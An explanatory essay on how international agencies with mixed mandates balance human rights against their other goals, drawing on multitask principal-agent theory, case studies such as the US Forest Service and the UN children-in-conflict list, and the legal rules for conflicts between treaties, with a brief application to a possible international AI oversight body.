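# Human rights in international agencies with mixed mandates, and the lessons for AI oversight bodies

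## What a mixed mandate is and where human rights stand in it

An international organisation is a body that states create, usually by treaty, for work they cannot do well alone, such as settling trade disputes, lending to poorer countries, controlling the drug market or protecting forests. Its mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states give it, in the treaty or in later decisions. Many of these organisations have more than one aim. Governments that want freer trade or less heroin have also promised to respect human rights, and they have asked a good number of organisations to pursue both aims.

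A mixed mandate has two or more objectives that can conflict. The founders may have written all of them into the treaty, or members may have added some decades later. The objectives may coexist for years without conflict. Then a police force that receives UN training starts torturing suspects, or a government threatens to stop paying unless the agency removes the country's name from a report, and somebody at headquarters has to choose between objectives. Sometimes nobody chooses, and one objective ends up with the staff and the money. The dominant objective is the one that in practice determines budgets, staffing and the measures of success, and it need not be the one that comes first in the treaty.

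### How an international organisation works

The International Law Commission, a panel of 34 legal experts under the UN General Assembly, defines an international organisation as a body that is founded by a treaty or similar instrument and has a legal personality separate from that of its members. The founding treaty sets the organisation's purposes and powers. A governing body of member states adopts policy and passes the budget, and the permanent staff, called the secretariat, does the work between meetings.

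The founding treaty of the United Nations is the Charter of 1945. The General Assembly, which has 193 members, is the governing body for the budget, and the Secretary-General heads the staff. The UN has a mixed mandate. *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (Mishra, 2025) lists the three areas of work that the budget has to cover, which UN officials call pillars: peace and security, sustainable development, and human rights.

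Member states are the organisation's principals, meaning that they delegate the task and judge the result. Daugirdas (2015), in *How and Why International Law Binds International Organizations*, points out that the organisation is also in some respects their equal. It can call states to account for breaches of international law, and immunity protects it from regulation by any single state. If the organisation is mainly a vehicle for its members, they may use it to do things that their own obligations forbid, but if it is closer to being their equal, they may be unable to control it, which Daugirdas calls the Frankenstein problem. The United Nations looks like a vehicle when one considers the Security Council and like an equal when one considers the Secretary-General. For human rights, the difference affects whether a critic should press the governments or the officials.

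The principals exert much of their control through money. Assessed contributions are compulsory dues. A formula that takes account of capacity to pay sets each state's share of the UN regular budget, from 0.001 per cent up to a ceiling of 22 per cent, which only the United States reaches. Voluntary contributions are gifts. Most are earmarked, which means the donor names a project or purpose and the organisation cannot spend the money on anything else. *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations* (Tamonan, 2026) puts the income of the whole UN system in 2024 at $68.3 billion. This included $13.8 billion in assessed contributions, $41.4 billion in earmarked contributions and only $5.3 billion in voluntary contributions that the agencies could spend as they saw fit.

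The earmarked share of UN funding also grew, from about 51 per cent in 2010 to around 61 per cent in 2023, according to MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses the performance of multilateral organisations. (In 2025 the problem was instead funding cuts, of up to half at some UN organisations.) In an agency with a mixed mandate, earmarking means that members can adopt a human rights policy together in the governing body and then each pay for other work, without anyone having voted against the policy. States can also move away from earmarking. In 2022, MOPAN reports, the members of the World Health Organization agreed to raise their assessed dues to cover half of its core budget by 2030–2031.

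### Whom human rights law binds

A human rights commitment is a treaty duty, policy or public pledge by which an organisation or its members undertake to respect human rights. States hold the primary duties, and a position paper by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, UNODC (2012), gives the standard account of them. Customary law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law, binds every state and includes the bans on torture, genocide and slavery. Treaties bind only the states that ratify or accede to them. A state can attach reservations to a treaty, and it can suspend some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but not others, such as the right to life.

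A state's human rights obligations usually have several elements. It must respect rights, so its own police may not torture. It must protect them by preventing other people from violating them. And it must fulfil them by providing what people need to enjoy them, such as courts or clinics.

Organisations' obligations are less settled, because states make human rights treaties for states to join. An organisation's obligations can come from its own constitution or from policies it adopts. In July 2011 the UN Secretary-General endorsed a policy of human rights due diligence for UN support to non-UN security forces. Such due diligence means assessing the risk that a partner will violate human rights, both before and during support, and acting on the result. Under the policy, UN staff may not support an army, police force or border service if there are substantial grounds to believe there is a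 real risk of grave violations and the authorities fail to take corrective steps.

The remaining source is general international law, which consists of custom and general legal principles. Lawyers disagree about how it applies to international organisations. In a 1980 advisory opinion about an agreement between the World Health Organization and Egypt, the International Court of Justice stated that general rules of international law bind international organisations. Daugirdas finds that statement unconvincing because the court gave no reasoning, but she reaches a similar conclusion. She argues that organisations are in the same position as states. They are bound by *jus cogens*, the few rules from which nobody may depart. With very narrow exceptions, treaties do not bind them without their consent. The rest of general international law applies by default, but states may agree on different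 rules in an organisation's charter, as long as they do not use the organisation to avoid their obligations to non-members.

Several organisations took much the same position in comments to the International Law Commission, treating their own charters as special rules that can displace the general ones. This position serves the organisations' interests, though Daugirdas reaches it from theory. The practical uncertainty is large. Scholars disagree, for instance, about whether the International Monetary Fund must ensure that its loan conditions do not impede a borrower's efforts to provide education. Because so much outside the charter is disputed, it matters a great deal where founders and members placed rights inside the mandate.

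### Three positions that rights can hold

An organisation can make human rights a stated goal, treat them as a limit on how it pursues its other goals, or leave them to another institution.

The UN Charter makes respect for human rights a goal. Article 1 lists encouraging it among the purposes of the United Nations, and Article 55 makes the organisation responsible for promoting it. Such a goal gives staff a direction but does not fix how much they must do or what they should give up for it, so officials can weigh it against peace or development and reach very different answers in good faith.

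Human rights are a limit on the work of Interpol, the organisation through which national police forces cooperate to catch suspects. Article 2(1) of its constitution requires its activities to conform to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and Article 3 bars it from political, military, religious and racial matters. When a member country asks for a notice, such as an alert about a wanted person, the General Secretariat checks the request against both articles. A limit gives a yes-or-no answer, but it is only as good as the check that enforces it, and for a long time outsiders could see little of Interpol's check. In November 2024, Interpol updated its collection of past practice and publicly explained how it applies the human rights test (INTERPOL, 2024). The previous edition, from 2013, covered only Article 3.

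The World Trade Organization (WTO) leaves labour rights to the International Labour Organization (ILO). In the WTO's *Singapore Ministerial Declaration* (1996), ministers renewed their commitment to core labour standards, named the ILO as the competent body to set and deal with them, and rejected their use for protectionist purposes. According to an archived page from the WTO website, as it stood in January 2009, no WTO council or committee worked on the subject, although the two secretariats cooperated on technical questions. Some governments had wanted labour standards inside the WTO because trade rules would give states a powerful incentive to improve working conditions. Many developing countries regarded the idea as disguised protectionism. Leaving the standards to the ILO settles who is responsible for them, but it also separates them from the incentive that the first group wanted. Agencies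 can also keep their distance from human rights for other reasons, such as the World Bank's ban on political considerations in lending.

Human rights can have more than one role in the same organisation. At the United Nations, they are a goal under the Charter and a limit under the due diligence policy, but a department focused on other work may still treat them as the responsibility of the human rights office in Geneva.

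### Override and sidelining

An override is a decision that knowingly puts another objective above a human rights commitment. Sidelining means neglecting the commitment without deciding to set it aside, for example because nobody provided the staff, money or measurement it needed. The people who suffer the consequences may see no difference between the two, but the evidence for each is different.

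Showing that an agency overrode a commitment requires a recorded decision, such as a vote, a memo or a public statement. The record must establish that the decision-makers knew of the commitment and preferred something else. Officials have little reason to write this down, so one episode from June 2016 is unusually useful.

The UN Secretary-General reports every year on children in armed conflict, and an annex known as the "list of shame" names the parties that fail to keep children safe. In 2016 the list included the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen. According to the American Society of International Law, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon announced on 6 June that he would temporarily remove the coalition, pending a joint review by the UN and the coalition. Three days later he explained why. The United Nations' *Content of report on conflict-affected children 'will not change,' asserts Ban*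 (2016) reports that someone had suggested to him that countries would withdraw funding from many UN programmes, and he feared that millions of other children would suffer as a result. He stood by the report's content and called undue pressure from member states unacceptable. The Saudi ambassador, Abdallah al-Mouallimi, issued a denial.

The record supports calling this an override. The list existed to name violators, Ban knew what the coalition had done and did not retract the finding, and he said what had outweighed it. This doesn't settle whether he was wrong. He was weighing harm to some children against harm to others, and if the threat was real, refusing might have done more harm than removing the coalition from the list did.

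The coalition's second removal from the list is harder to classify. After the coalition had spent three years on the list, Ban's successor, António Guterres, left it off in June 2020. *Yemen's dead and injured children haunt Saudi-led war* (DW, 2020) reports that this time he cited a sustained and significant decrease in the killing and maiming of children by air strikes. Humanitarian organisations objected, but his stated reason was a finding about the coalition's conduct, and calling the decision an override would require evidence that the reason was a pretext.

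Sidelining produces no such statement, so the evidence has to be a gap between what an organisation promised and what it spent, whom it employed or what results it measured. UN News' *Human rights cannot wait* (2026) puts the UN human rights office's share of the 2026 regular budget at $224.3 million, about 6.5 per cent of the $3.45 billion total. The office is the main one for one of the UN's three pillars, and its share is near the top of the 3 to 7 per cent that Swissinfo reports for human rights as a whole. It has laid off roughly 300 of its 2,000 staff and reduced its presence in 17 countries. It is also asking donors for another $400 million, well above what it gets from compulsory dues.

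These numbers suggest neglect but do not prove it by themselves. Volker Türk, who heads the office, describes its work as low in cost, so a third of the budget was never a sensible yardstick. The distribution of cuts across the pillars is more informative. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an advocacy group with a stake in the matter, reports that the Secretary-General's revised proposal of September 2025 cut human rights spending by 15 per cent, a deeper cut than the one for development. It also reports that the budget advisory committee then proposed cutting 117 posts, where he had proposed 105. The approved regular budget gave the office 10 per cent less than in 2025, a figure with a different baseline from ISHR's 15 per cent.

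Budget votes are also hard to place in one of the two categories. A vote to cut rights work was an override if delegates wanted less of that work, and sidelining if they cut nearly everything without looking closely at what went. Readers cannot tell which happened from the budget totals, but they might be able to from the committee's papers and debates.

Documents are weaker evidence. In the advocacy briefing *UN Common Position on drug policy*, Jelsma found a single mention of human rights in a 2001 guidance note on drugs for UN agencies. Such a count is a reason to check how the work is staffed, because one sentence backed by inspectors can have more effect than a chapter without them.

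The distinction matters most to someone trying to reform an agency. An office without investigators gains nothing from a rule about who may set rights aside and on what recorded grounds. Hiring investigators also does little good if the head of the organisation can remove their findings.

### Why the question arises for AI oversight

An AI oversight body is an organisation, existing or proposed, that sets rules for powerful AI systems or checks compliance with them. Suppose that states founded an international one whose stated purpose was safety, meaning the prevention of accidents and misuse. Defence and intelligence ministries would take an interest because they would want to use the same systems. Companies, and the governments that host them, would want rules that protect trade secrets and do not slow sales. The people whom such systems watch, sort or turn down would have claims to privacy,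 fair procedure and equal treatment. An inspector testing a system's safety might find that a member state is using it to pick out suspects by ethnicity, but the body would still need that state's permission, and perhaps its money, for the next inspection. Organisations with other main tasks have faced similar conflicts between access, funding and rights, and whoever drafts the body's mandate could learn from their record.

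## Why the objective that is easiest to measure tends to win

An organisation can neglect human rights even if none of its staff oppose them. Economists have a general explanation for this, which they developed for employees with more than one duty. The employee is an agent who works for a principal and has limited time. If the principal sees the results of one duty much more clearly than those of another, and rewards what it sees, the agent has a reason to neglect the second. In international agencies, member states are the principal and the secretariat is their agent, and a field office is in turn the agent of headquarters.

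Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the standard version of the argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They start from an American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Earlier economic models could not represent the opponents' worry because they gave the agent only one task, so a larger reward just led to more work on it. When the agent has two tasks, rewarding one also draws attention away from the other.

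### The multitask model

The agent chooses how much effort to give each task, and each extra bit of effort is harder for the agent than the last. The principal cannot see the effort itself, only a measure equal to the effort plus random error. It pays the agent a fixed sum plus a reward for each unit of measured result.

The error matters because the agent dislikes risk. A reward tied to a noisy measure turns part of the agent's income into a lottery, and the principal has to pay extra to make the agent accept it. In the simplest case the two tasks do not affect each other's cost and their errors are unrelated. The best reward for a task is then

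reward = B / (1 + r × c × σ²)

where B is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the task, r is the agent's aversion to risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. If the principal can measure the task perfectly, σ² is zero and the reward equals the full value B. If B, r and c are all 1, a variance of 1 cuts the reward to a half and a variance of 9 cuts it to a tenth. So the best reward falls as results become harder to observe, even though the task is worth as much as before.

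The problem is worse when the tasks are substitutes, meaning that effort on one makes effort on the other harder. The principal can then get more effort on the hard-to-measure task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for the competing task. If the hard-to-measure task can't be measured at all, the principal can only reduce the reward for the competing one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give an extreme case of this, in which a builder is remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless to the owner without some of what cannot be measured, the best contract pays a flat fee and no bonus for speed, even if the builder does not mind risk. The result depends on the assumption, which seems reasonable, that people will do a certain amount of work without any incentive and, on a flat fee,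 are willing to divide that work as the client asks.

In the model, measurable tasks crowd out the rest when the principal keeps rewarding the measurable tasks at full strength. A principal who understood the problem would reward them less strongly. People who cite the model for the crowding-out effect tend to leave this part out.

### An example with numbers

The numbers here are an illustration and describe no real agency. Suppose that the field office of a drug control agency divides its effort between helping the local police seize drugs, a, and preventing abuses by the same police, b. Its cost of effort is

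½(a² + b²) + ½ab

and the last term makes the two tasks compete. Headquarters gives the office a reward p for each unit of a and a reward q for each unit of b, in the form of budget, promotions or praise. The office maximises pa + qb minus its cost, so it increases each kind of effort until one more bit costs exactly what it earns. Differentiating with respect to a and then b gives two conditions:

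p = a + ½b

q = b + ½a

Solving them together gives a = 4/3 × (p − ½q) and b = 4/3 × (q − ½p).

With both rewards at 1, each effort is 4/3 × ½, or 2/3. Now suppose headquarters finds that it cannot verify claims about abuses prevented, and halves the reward for rights work. Effort on seizures rises to 4/3 × ¾, which is 1, and effort on rights falls to 4/3 × (½ − ½), which is 0. Headquarters gets no rights work even though it still offers a reward for it. By the second condition, when a is 1, the marginal cost of effort on rights starts at ½, which is already as much as the effort earns. If the cost had no ½ab term, the same rewards would produce efforts of 1 and ½, so halving the reward for rights work would only halve the effort on it.

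| Reward for seizures | Reward for rights work | Effort on seizures | Effort on rights work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| ¾ | ½ | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The third row shows the other way to get rights work done. Headquarters leaves the reward for rights at ½ and cuts the reward for seizures to ½ as well. Effort on rights recovers, but seizures fall. The fourth row shows what a well-informed headquarters would choose if it valued both tasks at 1, the office's aversion to risk were 1, the measure of seizures were perfect and the measure of rights work had an error variance of 1. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, which allows for competition between tasks, then sets the reward at ¾ for seizures and ½ for rights. Even though headquarters can count seizures without error, it sets the reward for them a quarter below their value because a higher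 reward would draw too much effort away from rights work.

The office in the example responds only to rewards. Many real officials would do some rights work anyway, as the builder does careful work on a flat fee, so the example is useful for showing the direction of the shift, but the zero is not literal.

### From employees to agencies

Governments rarely pay an agency for each unit of output, but Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that the model still fits US federal agencies. Congress can hold unpleasant hearings, change an agency's budget and widen or shrink its jurisdiction, and the president can block its initiatives and remove its political appointees. These tools are less precise than a bonus, and a legislature probably could not use them to set one reward at ¾ and another at ½. Using them also takes up time that delegation was supposed to save.

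Biber claims that agencies will systematically underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable goals. A goal that is hard to measure but helps with the main work will get done as a by-product. He adds that the distortion can occur even when officials want exactly what the legislature wants, because the legislature cannot be sure that they do and sets up monitoring and rewards regardless. It does not depend on lazy officials or on an industry that has captured its regulator.

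Even if an agency has every reason to find a better way of measuring a neglected goal, sometimes none exists or the one that exists costs too much. Rare animals hide, and the quality of a wilderness is partly a matter of taste. As for cost, a researcher in the mid-1980s estimated that tracking the yearly population of one major bird species in a single national forest could cost over $1 million a year.

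Biber is more interested in agencies that could measure a goal but don't. Public agencies often pay less than private employers, so they attract people who care about the agency's mission. A narrow mission also makes staff easier to evaluate and helps them show later employers what they achieved. Staff therefore have reasons to favor the original mission over a goal added decades after the agency's founding.

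His main case is the US Forest Service, which manages the national forests. Its founding law of 1897 concerned timber and water. Congress added recreation, grazing, wildlife and fish in 1960, and in 1976 it required the Service to maintain the diversity of plant and animal species. Logging nevertheless reached historic highs in the 1980s. Managers judged field staff by whether they met timber quotas. Until 2000 the planning rules required a specific quantity of timber, while other goals had only vaguer standards, such as keeping animal populations viable. Some of the Service's forest-planning computer models required a minimum timber output regardless of the effect on other resources.

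Information about wildlife was scarce, partly because the Forest Service was slow to look for it. In the 1970s biologists warned that logging old forests in the Pacific Northwest threatened the spotted owl. According to a history that Biber cites, Service officials had a "fundamental desire not to know more", since knowledge could only get in the way of existing plans. In 1991 Congress's auditors found that the Service and another land agency usually failed to do the wildlife monitoring their plans called for.

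Most of this was sidelining, since nobody repealed the wildlife goal or announced that timber came first. But an official who avoids a survey because of what it might find has come close to making a decision. The same ambiguity can arise with human rights. An agency that never asks how its police partners treat detainees will have no record of knowingly ignoring abuse.

Biber admits that the outcome had more than one possible cause. The White House and powerful members of Congress were pressing for more logging, which might have produced the same result even if owls had been as easy to count as logs. He gives weight to evidence from inside the agency, such as its hiring, training and slow collection of data. The case shows that the mechanism is plausible, but not how much of the outcome was due to measurement.

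### Several principals, one profession and a gap between words and money

Biber deliberately leaves disagreement among principals out of his theory and treats Congress as one body. That simplification fits his own case, the Forest Service, poorly. Congress as a whole passed the wildlife laws, but the subcommittees that wrote the Service's budget drew a disproportionate share of their members from timber districts and wanted timber produced. They could put timber quantities into committee reports, which the full Congress had no power to amend. Part of the Service's income also came from timber sales, so less logging could mean fewer jobs at the agency.

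Perhaps Congress was getting what it wanted. Biber considers this possibility and replies that legislators have often been dissatisfied with how agencies balance their goals, and have tried to correct it. His reply is fair for agencies in general but less convincing for the Forest Service in the 1980s, because one part of Congress was funding the imbalance that another part had legislated against.

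Earmarked funding makes this problem worse for international organisations because no single headquarters sets both p and q. A government that pays for patrol boats and asks for a count of seizures raises p by itself, and it may never speak to the government that wants more attention to detainees. Even if every donor acts sensibly about its own project, their combined rewards can leave the organisation doing no rights work.

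The basic model also omits professional culture. In the 1950s over 90 per cent of the Forest Service's professional employees were foresters. The Service used a probation period to screen out people who did not fit, transferred the rest often enough that they were loyal to the Service rather than to a place, and filled its senior posts from within. The forestry profession was about growing and harvesting timber. A ranger with this training did not need a quota to care about timber, and may have sincerely thought that wildlife meant mostly deer.

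An agency's culture and its rewards usually favor the same goal, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Biber reports a rare exception, a survey of Forest Service employees from the early 1990s. The staff thought the agency should put goals like wildlife and recreation first, but that timber was still its real priority. The workforce had become more diverse by then, and attitudes had changed before the agency had. Hiring people who believe in a neglected goal probably helps, and Biber credits it with part of the Service's later shift, but those people still have to meet quotas set by others.

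The multitask model assumes a principal who wants both tasks done, but some principals mainly want credit for having asked and never meant to fund the commitment. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan 2012) draws on the political scientist David Mayhew's observation that voters respond to positions more than to achievements. Legislators who know this will write laws "long on goals but short on means to achieve them".

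Organisation scholars use the term organised hypocrisy for an agency that lives with such a gap by answering some demands in words and others with money and staff. This does not require anyone to lie. The people who draft the human rights policy may believe every line of it while other people control the budget, so a new policy is poor evidence that the agency's priorities have changed. If the policy changes no budget, promotion or measure of success, q stays the same and the model gives no reason to expect behaviour to change.

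### Evidence from 144 agencies

One weakness of case studies like that of the Forest Service is that people write about agencies that went wrong. Carrigan looked across the US federal government to see whether regulators that also have other jobs perform worse in general. Reformers had blamed such regulators after the financial crisis, the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the Fukushima nuclear accident, and had taken away some of their other jobs.

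He measured performance with the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which the White House budget office used to grade nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. He took the results score, which ran from 0 to 100, for 1,062 programmes and averaged the scores within each of 144 agencies, weighting them by funding. He classed 38 agencies as mixed regulators, meaning that they ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants or research.

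The mixed regulators averaged 47.9 points and the other agencies 56.9. If the two groups performed alike, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. After Carrigan controlled for funding and the agency's political leaning, the gap was about 9.5 points, or a fifth of the average mixed regulator's score. It was the same size when he compared agencies within the same department.

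That difference is substantial, but it does not fit the multitask model. If one objective had been winning at the other's expense, as the model would suggest, the mixed regulators should have done well on one kind of programme and badly on the other. They scored 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest. A bigger budget share for regulation made no clear difference either. Doing several things at once did not generally go with lower scores. Of six other types of programme, only services that federal employees deliver directly scored significantly lower when combined with something else.

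One reason may be that PART was not designed to detect neglect. It rated programmes largely on the goals in their plans, so an agency could drop an objective that had no goal attached without changing its score. Those are the objectives the theory expects agencies to neglect. Carrigan's figures are therefore better evidence that mixing missions harms performance than that agencies favour the mission that is easiest to measure.

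He also tested the most popular explanation, which is that staff with conflicting goals lose track of their purpose. In federal surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29 per cent of employees at mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals and priorities, compared with 32 per cent elsewhere. Controlling for this reduced the gap from 9.5 points to 8.2, so confusion about goals explained about 14 per cent of it. In the comparison within departments, it explained almost none of the gap.

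The scores call for some caution. Budget examiners awarded them under President George W. Bush, and conservative agencies did better. An agency as conservative as the Department of the Interior tended to score 11 points higher than one like the Department of Labor, a larger difference than the whole gap Carrigan was studying. He controlled for political leaning as well as the data allowed, but he could not follow agencies over time because the budget office did not regrade every programme each year. Governments may also give mixed mandates to agencies whose work would be difficult under any arrangement. And all 144 agencies answered to one national government, which is much simpler than answering to 193 governments.

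### Why a badly performing mixture may still be the better choice

If confusion explains so little of the gap, most of it must have another cause. Carrigan's suggestion relies on a distinction between goals and tasks, since two goals can conflict even when the tasks that serve them depend on each other. For example, the people who decide where a company may drill and the people who inspect its rigs have different goals, but they need many of the same facts about the seabed.

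His example is the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling at the time of the 2010 spill. Before it was created in 1982, two agencies had shared the offshore work and coordinated it badly, and one of them had neglected oil revenue collection. The new agency's designers put the promotion and regulation of offshore drilling in one division to coordinate them, and put revenue in a separate division so that nobody would neglect it.

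Carrigan is unconvinced by critics who, after the spill, blamed the mixture of tax collection and oversight, since the two divisions had little to do with each other. Their separation instead led to poor coordination when they did need to cooperate. Promoting development and regulating it were linked closely enough for one to undermine the other, and he concedes that development came first. He attributes this mainly to political pressure and public opinion, which would have affected the regulator even if it had been a separate agency.

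He turns the argument into a formal model in which a politician decides whether to give two goals to one agency or to two. The officials in the model want whatever the politician wants, so they don't shirk. Combining the goals makes officials less sure what to do but makes related tasks easier to coordinate. Which effect is larger depends on how much the tasks depend on each other and how much the politician values each goal. It also depends on whether outside events, such as a jump in the oil price or a shift in public opinion, tend to move both goals in the same direction.

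Agency structure can deal with confusion or poor coordination when only one is present, but when both are, every available design may be inefficient. The politician can then be right to combine two missions in one agency, even though it performs worse than single-mission agencies.

The 9.5 points compare mixed regulators with agencies that have other jobs. Nobody observed the same regulators after a split, so the 9.5 points don't show what a split would do. The same caution applies to human rights work inside an organisation with another main task. The drug control office in the example could hand its rights work to an independent unit with no interest in seizures. That unit would have a clear purpose, but it would have to ask the seizures staff which police stations get the equipment, who commands them and when the next raid is.

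## Legal rules for settling conflicts between a mandate and human rights

International law has rules for deciding what an agency's staff must do when two legal obligations conflict. Lawyers apply them in a rough order, starting with rules that might remove the conflict before turning to rules that decide which obligation prevails. The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) sets out the rules in 42 conclusions. The Commission took up the subject because states had developed trade law, environmental law, human rights law and other specialised fields without coordinating them. It relied mainly on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties.

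To see how the rules work, suppose that one treaty obliges a government to eradicate opium poppy and another obliges it to protect people's access to food. The cheapest way to eradicate the poppy is to spray it from aircraft, but the spray also kills the beans in the next field.

### Interpretation that avoids the conflict

Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. The International Law Commission draws from it a presumption that states do not intend a treaty to contradict generally recognised principles of international law. When several rules bear on one issue, the interpreter should try to read them as a single set of compatible obligations.

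This is enough in the poppy case. The drug treaty requires the government to eradicate the plants but not to use aircraft, so the government can comply with both treaties by pulling them up by hand. Many apparent conflicts between a mandate and human rights can be resolved in this way, because mandates tend to specify the aim but not the means.

Harmonising two rules does not always favour the human right. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the ban on arbitrary killing still applies in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary.

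Lawyers also disagree about which outside treaties count. In a dispute over European restrictions on genetically modified products, a WTO panel considered only treaties that bind every WTO member. That test would exclude most human rights treaties, because a treaty fails it if even one member has not ratified. Koskenniemi's *Fragmentation of international law*, the study behind the Commission's conclusions, rejected the panel's view in a critique that the International Economic Law and Policy Blog (2006) called remarkable.

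The Commission also advises that if a treaty uses an open or evolving concept, the interpreter may consider law that developed after the treaty was written. This matters for old organisations because a word like "political" in a treaty from the 1940s need not keep its 1940s meaning.

### Savings clauses, specific rules and later rules

If no reasonable reading reconciles the two treaties, a lawyer looks for a savings clause, which sets out how a treaty relates to other obligations. For example, Article 14(2) of the 1988 drug trafficking convention requires measures against illicit cultivation to respect fundamental human rights. The exceptions in Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) serve a related purpose in trade law. The Commission recommends that such clauses be as clear and specific as possible, refer to particular provisions and, where appropriate, include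 a means of settling disputes. Article 14(2) would stop the spraying in the example only if access to food counts as a fundamental right, and the clause doesn't list which rights are fundamental.

Without a savings clause, lawyers use two maxims, that specific law prevails over general law and that later law prevails over earlier law. The first makes sense because a specific rule usually fits the circumstances better. But the drug treaty is more specific about poppy and the other treaty is more specific about food, so each side can invoke the maxim. The Commission accepts that lawyers can decide how much weight specificity deserves only by looking at the context. It also lists reasons to apply the general rule instead, such as when the specific rule would harm third parties who benefit from the general one. The farmers in the example signed neither treaty and could fairly claim to be such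 third parties.

Ranking treaties by date gives odd results. The 1988 drug convention would prevail over the two main human rights covenants of 1966 but not over the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, although nobody negotiated any of them with that sequence in mind. The International Law Commission therefore considers the maxim that a later treaty prevails strongest for treaties within one field. When treaties from different fields conflict, states should try to carry out both. A state that cannot do so risks responsibility for breaching one of them, and no general rule determines which one it should breach.

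In practice, the outcome depends heavily on who hears the case. In *Slivenko v. Latvia* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights refused to let an earlier treaty between Latvia and Russia limit the European Convention on Human Rights. That court exists to apply the Convention, and a body that exists to apply some other treaty might well have started from that treaty instead. For disputes that involve more than one field of law, the Commission urges special attention to the independence of whoever settles them.

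### The argument from Article 103 of the UN Charter

Advocates of drug policy reform make a more ambitious argument, which would settle the matter for all drug treaties. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, if members' Charter obligations conflict with their obligations under any other international agreement, "their obligations under the present Charter shall prevail". Article 55 commits the United Nations to promoting universal respect for human rights, and in Article 56 members pledge joint and separate action to achieve this. *Recalibrating the Regime* (Barrett, Lines and colleagues, 2008) combines these provisions to argue that if respect for human rights is a Charter obligation and a drug convention is another international agreement, human rights prevail.

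Barrett and his co-authors, most of whom worked for harm reduction and human rights groups, support this by pointing to the UN's structure. The Charter names human rights among the UN's purposes, whereas states conceived drug control as one part of its wider aims. The General Assembly has also stated that drug control must fully conform to the Charter and respect human rights. Other writers argue similarly from Articles 55 and 56 of the Charter. In a 2006 World Bank magazine, Bernards Mudho, a UN expert on debt, argued that these articles oblige all states to cooperate on economic and social rights.

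The argument is weak on what the Charter duty requires. Article 55 describes what the organisation shall promote, and Article 56 is a pledge to help. Neither lists any rights or any acts that a state must avoid. The Commission defines a conflict as two rules that point to incompatible decisions, but a duty to promote respect for human rights seldom requires a particular decision about, say, a prison sentence for possession.

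The detailed rights are in the covenants, but the covenants count as "other" agreements under Article 103, so it does not rank them above the drug treaties. Advocates can reply that the Universal Declaration and the covenants spell out what the Charter left vague. This is a reasonable way to read the Charter, but applying Article 103 on that basis would give Charter rank to treaties that states negotiated separately, ratified selectively and qualified with reservations.

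The Charter's vagueness on human rights has limits. In 1971 the International Court of Justice held that South Africa's racial laws in Namibia were a flagrant violation of the Charter's purposes and principles. The Article 103 argument is therefore fairly strong against a treaty that required systematic racial discrimination. It is much weaker in disputes over sentencing, policing or treatment, which make up most of the conflict between drug control and human rights. The same distinction applies to trade agreements.

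Article 103 can also work against human rights. The Commission notes that it covers binding Security Council decisions as well as the Charter's own articles. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on it to rule that a Security Council resolution qualified the right to liberty of Hilal Al-Jedda, whom British forces had held in Iraq without charge. Four years later the European Court of Human Rights found for him by interpreting the resolution differently. The court presumed that the Council does not intend to make states violate human rights unless it says so clearly, and therefore found no conflict for Article 103 to resolve.

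Even supporters of reform do not always rely on a hierarchy. In March 2019 a coalition of governments and UN agencies published guidelines on human rights and drug policy. As Eliason and Howse explain in *Towards Global Governance* (2020), the guidelines treat drug control and human rights duties as concurrent and call for harmonising them in full accordance with human rights law. This gives human rights priority in interpretation without ranking them above the drug treaties. Eliason and Howse see the practical appeal of this approach for governments that already want reform, but worry that it lends legitimacy to a punitive system that the guidelines barely criticise.

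### Peremptory norms

Peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*, rank above all of these rules. The examples the Commission cites most often are the bans on aggression, slavery, genocide, racial discrimination, apartheid and torture, along with basic humanitarian law and the right to self-determination. A rule that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, whereas one that conflicts with the Charter is inapplicable only to the extent of the conflict.

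The effect is strong, but the list is short and omits privacy, health care and protection from eviction, which are more likely to be at stake when a bank funds a dam or an agency runs a database. Mandates also rarely require anyone to do what the list forbids. No drug treaty requires torture, for example, so the ban on torture does not invalidate the drug treaties, but a government cannot cite them to justify torturing a dealer.

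### How far the rules bind organisations

Most of these rules concern states. Article 103 applies to the obligations of UN members, and neither Interpol nor the World Bank is one. A lawyer challenging an agency itself must rely mostly on the agency's charter and general international law.

The usual authority for applying general international law to organisations is the International Court of Justice's 1980 opinion, whose thin reasoning Daugirdas criticised. The World Health Organization was considering moving its regional office out of Alexandria, and the court advised that the organisation and Egypt had to consult each other in good faith and allow a reasonable period of notice. The case did not involve human rights, so the opinion does not show which human rights duties organisations have.

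In 2011 the Commission completed a set of articles on the responsibility of international organisations. An organisation is responsible for conduct that the law attributes to it and that breaches one of its obligations. It can also be responsible for knowingly helping a state to commit a wrongful act, if the act would be wrongful for the organisation too. Member states cannot escape their own duties by getting an organisation to do what they may not do. According to an independent expert's report to the UN Human Rights Council, states have a related duty in development lending to ensure that the projects of financial institutions do not harm human rights.

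The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly only took note of them. They set out only what follows when an organisation breaches a duty it already has, so they create no new human rights duties.

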